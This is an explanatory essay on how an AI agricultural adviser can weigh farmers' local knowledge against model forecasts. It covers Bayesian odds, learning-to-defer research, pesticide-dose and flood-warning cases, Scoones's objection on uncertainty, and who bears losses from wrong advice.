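Collecting forecasts without the reasons behind them could ease the conflict. The Nganyi could submit a dated forecast each season without revealing the signs they used. Anyone could then compare the forecasts with the rainfall, and an adviser could use the results to judge how much weight to give them.

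## How should an adviser decide when to defer?

An adviser should first find out what the disagreement is about. If the farmer reports what is happening in her own field, the adviser should normally believe her. If she disagrees about the coming weather, the adviser should weight her forecast and the model's by how accurate each has been for that place and lead time. If she doesn't want to take the risk, that's her decision. Nobody seems to have tested this rule as a whole, but an adviser that keeps the right records could test most of it.

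### What the farmer means by "not yet"

A farmer who answers a planting message with "not yet" could have any of these reasons:

| The farmer's reason | What they disagree about | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Last night's rain missed my field." | What is happening now | Accept the report and update the advice |
| "The honey tree hasn't flowered, so the rains will be late." | What will happen | Combine her forecast with the model's, using their records |
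| "I can't afford to lose the seed." | How much risk to take | Keep the forecast and help her wait |

A farmer's statement that "It's too dry to sow" could be any of the three, so a chatbot should ask what she has seen before answering. This isn't possible in a text message, but the message can include a condition, such as "If your field has already had several days of good rain, this forecast may not apply to you." That line would have helped farmers in the parts of India where the rains started before the first message of 2025.

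A farmer's report about her own field deserves a lot of weight because she is rarely wrong about it. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that it rained there last night, and she says it didn't. If farmers report "no rain" after 95% of dry nights and only 2% of wet ones, her report lowers the chance of rain to about 8%. The adviser should still check a report if acting on a wrong one could do serious harm, since a speech model may have transcribed her words incorrectly or she may have missed a light shower.

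### Combining forecasts with odds

The 8% comes from Bayes' rule, which also works for forecasts. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 30% chance gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

Each new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears when the event is going to happen, divided by how often it appears when it isn't. A ratio above 1 makes the event more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If the sources are independent given the outcome,

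posterior odds = prior odds × model's ratio × farmer's ratio

"Independent given the outcome" means that among weeks when the rains start, knowing the model's forecast doesn't help predict which signs the farmer saw, and the same is true among weeks when the rains don't start.

Suppose the historical record gives a 30% chance that the rains start this week. The model's forecast has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the farmer's signs, which point to a late start, have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The farmer will plant if the chance that the rains start this week is at least 50%.

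| Evidence | Odds | Chance of onset | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.43 | 30% | Waits |
| Record and model | 0.43 × 3 = 1.29 | 56% | Plants |
| Record, model and independent signs | 1.29 × 0.5 = 0.64 | 39% | Waits |
| Record, model and signs that mostly repeat the model's information | 1.29 × 0.8 = 1.03 | 51% | Plants, but only just |

The signs a local practitioner observes change her decision if they are independent of the model, but not if they mostly repeat what the model already includes. In either case, the adviser does not have to choose between the practitioner and the model.

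The disagreement matters only to some farmers. A neighbour who needs an 80% chance before he plants should wait in all four rows, and one who needs only 25% should plant in all four. An adviser could therefore first check whether resolving the disagreement would change what the farmer does.

An adviser can calculate the ratios from the same counts as the HK score. For a forecast of rain, the ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. In the northern Ghana test of the DROP app, the scientific forecast correctly predicted rain on about 85% of rainy days and wrongly predicted it on about 26% of dry ones, so the ratio was about 3.3 for a forecast of rain and about 0.2 for a forecast of dry weather. These figures are for next-day forecasts and can't be used for onset.

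### When the signs repeat the model

To find out how much a farmer's signs add to a model's forecast, researchers should look only at past weeks when the forecast was about the same. Imagine 160 such weeks, pooled from many villages, in which the model gave about 56%. The rains started in 90 of them. Farmers saw contrary signs in 36 of those 90 weeks (40%) and in 35 of the other 70 (50%). The ratio is 40 / 50 = 0.8, as in the last row of the table.

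Even with 160 weeks, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.57 to 1.13, which gives a chance of onset between 42% and 59%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because neighbouring villages share the same weather. The farmer with the 50% threshold still wouldn't know whether to plant or wait. But when the chance of onset is this close to her threshold, the two choices have similar value on average, so she loses little by following her own judgement.

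A ratio also goes out of date as the model improves. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, study a method that multiplies a model's probabilities by how often a person gives each answer for each true outcome, the same calculation as above. They prove that as the model approaches the best possible forecast from the information it has, the independence assumption fails and the combined probabilities become less calibrated. They found the same in tests with people classifying images. As a weather model gets better at predicting humidity, its forecasts will already include more of the information a farmer gets from dew, so developers would have to measure the ratio for dew again whenever they replaced the model.

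People often miss this kind of overlap when they combine forecasts themselves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent although both draw on some of the same evidence. When the overlap is small, the AI helps. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a much better one improves them. When it is large, leaving the decision to either the person or the AI alone is always better.

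In the planting example, a farmer who applies her own ratio of 0.5 to the model's 56% double counts evidence and gets 39%, when the right answer is 51%. That's a reason for the adviser to do the combining whenever it has the records. However, farmers in the Telangana trial mostly gave the forecast too little weight, so it isn't clear that double counting is the error farmers usually make.

Adding another source doesn't always help either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested this in a contest to forecast the success of new business ventures. Simple averages and votes rarely beat the best single forecaster and often did worse once they included weaker ones. The odds calculation avoids this in principle, because a useless source has a ratio of 1, but someone has to measure that ratio first.

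### Algorithms that learn when to defer

Computer scientists call a related approach learning to defer. An algorithm learns from past cases when to answer by itself and when to hand the case to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two parts together: a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction. The goal is to minimise the average cost

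E[ cost of the classifier's error, if it answers + cost of the expert's error, if it defers ]

If all mistakes are equally bad and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when

P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

where *x* is what the system knows about the case and *y* is a possible answer. The right side is the chance that the system's best answer is correct.

Asking an expert usually takes time or money, which the developer can count as an addition to the expert's error rate. Suppose a chatbot's best guess about a crop disease has a 70% chance of being right and an extension officer would be right 85% of the time. If the developer counts a call to the officer as a tenth of a mistake, deferring has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, compared with 0.30 for answering, so the chatbot should refer the question to the officer. If its guess had an 80% chance of being right, it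 should answer.

Training both parts together helps when the model is small. If officers are good at diagnosing maize diseases and poor at diagnosing cassava diseases, the classifier can specialise in cassava. A classifier trained without regard to the officers might be mediocre at both.

This method suits questions that need one answer from one source, such as which disease is on a leaf. It suits rain forecasts less well, because deferring replaces the model's forecast with the practitioner's, and combining their two probabilities is usually better.

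Learning to defer also has a problem with private information. Nobody can do better than the best possible prediction from *x* unless they know something that isn't in *x*. The farmer's knowledge that her soil is dry is therefore a good reason to defer, but the rejector has to choose without it, so the method is weakest where she has the most to add. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector has to be accurate enough to find the cases where the model does better and those where the person does, and that this becomes impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. In practice, the chatbot should ask about the soil before it decides. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) moves toward this with a system that also chooses what extra information to obtain.

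### Too few outcomes to learn from

Each training example needs the case, the expert's answer and the correct answer. Farming chatbots have millions of cases but few records of what happened in the field. Developers also have thousands of questions with answers from agronomists, but they treat those answers as correct. The expert is never wrong in that data, so an algorithm trained on it would always defer if asking the expert carried no penalty.

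*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to weather advice. Its system forecasts a series such as Delhi's daily temperature and can use another forecaster's prediction instead, at a penalty. It learns how the forecasters' errors move together, so after consulting one it can also update its estimates of the others' errors. In a village, one farmer's report could similarly change how much weight the adviser gives her neighbours' reports.

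On the Delhi data, the system paid for only eight forecasts in 472 days and had the lowest total cost of the nine methods tested, about 1% below the next best. But the "experts" were four statistical models, and the system used data from 1,096 earlier days to prepare. That is three years of daily temperature records, but the rains start only once a year, so collecting as many observations of their start in one village would take 1,096 years.

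Other recent work aims to reduce the data needed. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) asks experts less often during training, which saves their time but doesn't supply the missing outcomes. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) learns about each expert from a handful of past decisions, but its ten experts were simulated. Each was always right about some categories and always wrong about the rest, which made them easier to learn about than any real farmer. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lists among its limitations the lack of real human experts and the assumption that experts don't change.

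*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops that last assumption. Its experts come and go and can become less reliable. The system gets feedback only on whether the source it chose was right, so it sometimes has to pick a source at random to learn about the others. The paper's general bound on the system's average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks with the cube root of the number of decisions, so halving the bound takes eight times as many decisions.

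Choosing at random between the farmer's judgment and the model's would be hard to justify for planting advice, but an adviser can compare their rain forecasts without doing so. The choice of forecast doesn't affect the rain, so the adviser can save both forecasts every day and score them. Advice about irrigation or pesticides can't be compared this way, because nobody sees what would have happened to the crop under the other advice.

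### What to do without a track record

In most villages, nobody has yet measured how reliable the farmer's signs are. The adviser should then send the model's probability unchanged, show her signs next to it, and tell her that they are untested there. It should not choose a ratio of 0.5 because she sounds confident, since no data would support that number.

The order in which people hear the forecasts matters. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using AI across ten datasets, including ones on diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In the usual way, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement.

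The alternative did better in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. People who saw the AI's answer mostly kept their own. When the AI was right and they disagreed with it, they switched only 34% of the time, while the second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The alternative did worse when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the AI's answer after giving their own. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the gains were larger than the losses.

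None of the tasks involved farming, but an adviser could use the same method to predict tomorrow's rain by asking an experienced neighbour who hasn't heard either forecast. The neighbour would have to look at the farmer's soil to tell whether it is wet, and shouldn't decide how much the farmer can risk. The people and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and there are too few extension officers to consult that often.

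While the evidence is unclear, the adviser should suggest steps that the farmer can reverse or limit. For example, the farmer could prepare the land without sowing, wait for the evening forecast before applying fertiliser, or plant only part of the field.

Planting part of the field can still be worse than waiting. Suppose the farmer gains 20 if early planting works and loses 80 if it fails. If the model is right, the rains have a 90% chance of holding, and planting everything gains her 10 on average. If her signs are right, the chance is 60% and she loses 20 on average. Planting a quarter of the field gains 2.5 if the model is right and loses 5 if her signs are. If she thinks the two are equally likely to be right, she expects to lose 5 by planting everything, 1.25 by planting a quarter and nothing by waiting, so on these figures she should wait.

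A family that plants part of its field now and the rest in three weeks will rarely get the best possible harvest, but it is less likely to end up with nothing. That protection can matter more than a higher average harvest if one bad season would force the family to sell land. The family may have to hire oxen twice, though, which could cancel the benefit.

Whatever the farmer decides, the adviser should record the model's forecast, her forecast, her decision and the rain that followed. After a season it can use these records to set the ratios, settle the rule, and test it on the next season against the model alone. In the earlier example, a farmer's forecast moved the model's 40% chance of rain to 60% or 27%, depending on what she predicted. Reliably confirming a benefit of that size would take roughly 260 days, or two to three rainy seasons, even if each day were independent. The test should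 also count how often the combined forecast would have changed a decision, since a better score is little use to a farmer who would have planted anyway.

### Pesticides and floods

An adviser shouldn't raise a pesticide dose above the official limit because a farmer says the higher dose works. The farmer can see whether the insects died, but she can't see residue on the food or slow damage to her own health, so her experience doesn't show her what dose is safe. The people who eat the crop or live next to the field share the risk, and she can't accept it for them.

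The adviser should still believe what she reports about the crop's age or the pest, and it can agree readily if she wants to spray less or not at all. It shouldn't trust its own memory for the dose either. *AI in Agriculture*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, warns that confident but incorrect AI answers could be costly on farms. The adviser should take the dose from the approved label for that product and crop. If it can't find the label, it should give no dose and send her to an officer.

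A local sign of flooding should be able to add a warning but not cancel one. *Traditional Knowledge Adds Another Dimension to Climate Forecasting* (Critical Zone News, 2026) reports that people in southern Malawi watch for muddy water coming down the Shire River. Someone upstream who reports muddy, rising water may have information that the flood model lacks, and a false alarm does much less harm than a missed flood.

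Cancelling a warning would take very strong evidence. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of a flood, and moving to higher ground costs a thousandth of what a family would lose if they stayed and it flooded. By the cost-loss rule, they should move if the chance is above 0.1%. A reassuring sign that is twice as common when no flood follows as when one does lowers the chance only to 2.6%. To bring it below 0.1%, the sign would have to be more than 50 times as common when no flood follows, and no village has seen enough floods to show that.

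Repeated false alarms reduce trust, so forecasters should improve their warnings and tell people the chance of a flood as well as what to do. An adult who doubts a warning may still decide to stay, but the adviser shouldn't withhold it from her neighbours because of her doubts.

### Scoones's objection

All of these calculations need probabilities, and sometimes nobody knows them. Ian Scoones, who studies farming in Zimbabwe, makes this objection to the OpenAI Foundation's forecasting programme in *Can AI models help farmers in the face of uncertainty?* (2026). He distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. He argues that weather and climate will always involve uncertainty, and that treating it as risk is dangerous because it makes people overconfident.

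Scoones gives several reasons to expect trouble with AI models in Africa. Developers may have trained them on data from places with different soils and climates. Hazards such as drought and heat can also combine, with effects that emerge over time. Farmers already compare official forecasts with the wind, the behaviour of animals and their own experience, and Scoones wants extension workers to help them deliberate among these sources. *Rethinking with uncertainty* (The Zimbabwean, 2026) makes the wider case for bringing different kinds of knowledge together in democratic decisions about issues such as climate change.

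Scoones accepts that better AI forecasts can help farmers, as the trials in India appear to show, but he argues that some uncertainty will remain.

The strongest reply is that people can check a forecast's probabilities against what happened without fully understanding the weather. If past forecasts were well calibrated, farmers can use the next one, however chaotic the atmosphere is. The Indian blend was well calibrated on years that Aitken and colleagues had held back for testing.

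A farmer's decision depends on the odds even if she never states them. If she stands to gain 20 or lose 80, she needs an 80% chance of success to break even on average, however long she deliberates. After a group has heard the radio forecast, the elder and the chatbot, someone still has to decide how much to believe each one, and a record of past forecasts is better evidence than status or confidence.

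This reply works for forecasts that people can check many times. It is much weaker for a rare combination of drought and heat in Zimbabwe, where there may be only a few past cases and the climate has changed since. Good calibration in India isn't evidence of good calibration there. In such a case, Scoones is right that a precise percentage would mislead people, so the adviser shouldn't send one.

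An adviser that can't tell which source is right can often still help by giving a range. If all the credible sources put the chance of success between 20% and 70%, a farmer who needs 80% should wait regardless. A neighbour who needs 50% has a harder choice, because the sources disagree about whether the chance is high enough. He most needs to talk it over, preferably after everyone has written down a forecast.

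### Who pays when the advice is wrong?

At present the farmer usually makes this decision. Food For Mzansi's *El Niño* (2026) states in its headline that livestock farmers need "financial buffers, not just forecasts". *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that sharing a decision between a person and a model can also make it unclear who is responsible.

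A loss doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Suppose 1,000 farmers receive a calibrated forecast of a 10% risk of loss, and all of them plant. If 900 gain 20 each and 100 lose 80 each, the average gain is 10. A forecaster who had to compensate the 100 who lost would need to collect 8 from every farmer, which would be an insurance scheme and should be funded and priced as one.

The forecaster should be responsible for avoidable mistakes, such as sending the forecast for the wrong district, ignoring a report that the field is already wet, or letting a chatbot invent a dose. Its responsibility should also grow with its control over the decision. A service that tells a farmer to plant has a stronger duty to share the loss than one that gives her a 30% risk and leaves the decision to her.

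By the same reasoning, lenders and seed programmes shouldn't require farmers to follow the forecast. This overrides what the farmer knows about her field and how much she can risk, and the Ceará programme showed how much farmers can resent it. It also makes the advice harder to improve, because if everyone has to plant on the recommended date, nobody finds out how the farmers who disagreed would have done.

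Insurers have a better argument for conditions. Without insurance, the farmer in this example would not plant when the chance of failure is 60%, because she would lose 40 on average. If a policy refunds the 80 whenever a planted crop fails, she gains 8 on average by planting, and the insurer covers a crop that will probably fail.

The insurer can avoid this without telling her when to plant. It can pay out when measured rain arrives late or stops for too long, whether or not she has planted, so she has no reason to gamble with the seed. This is called index insurance, and Scoones warns that it has many pitfalls. One is that rain may fall on a gauge 10 km away but miss her field, so she loses the crop and gets nothing. Her reports could also help here by showing the insurer where it needs more gauges.
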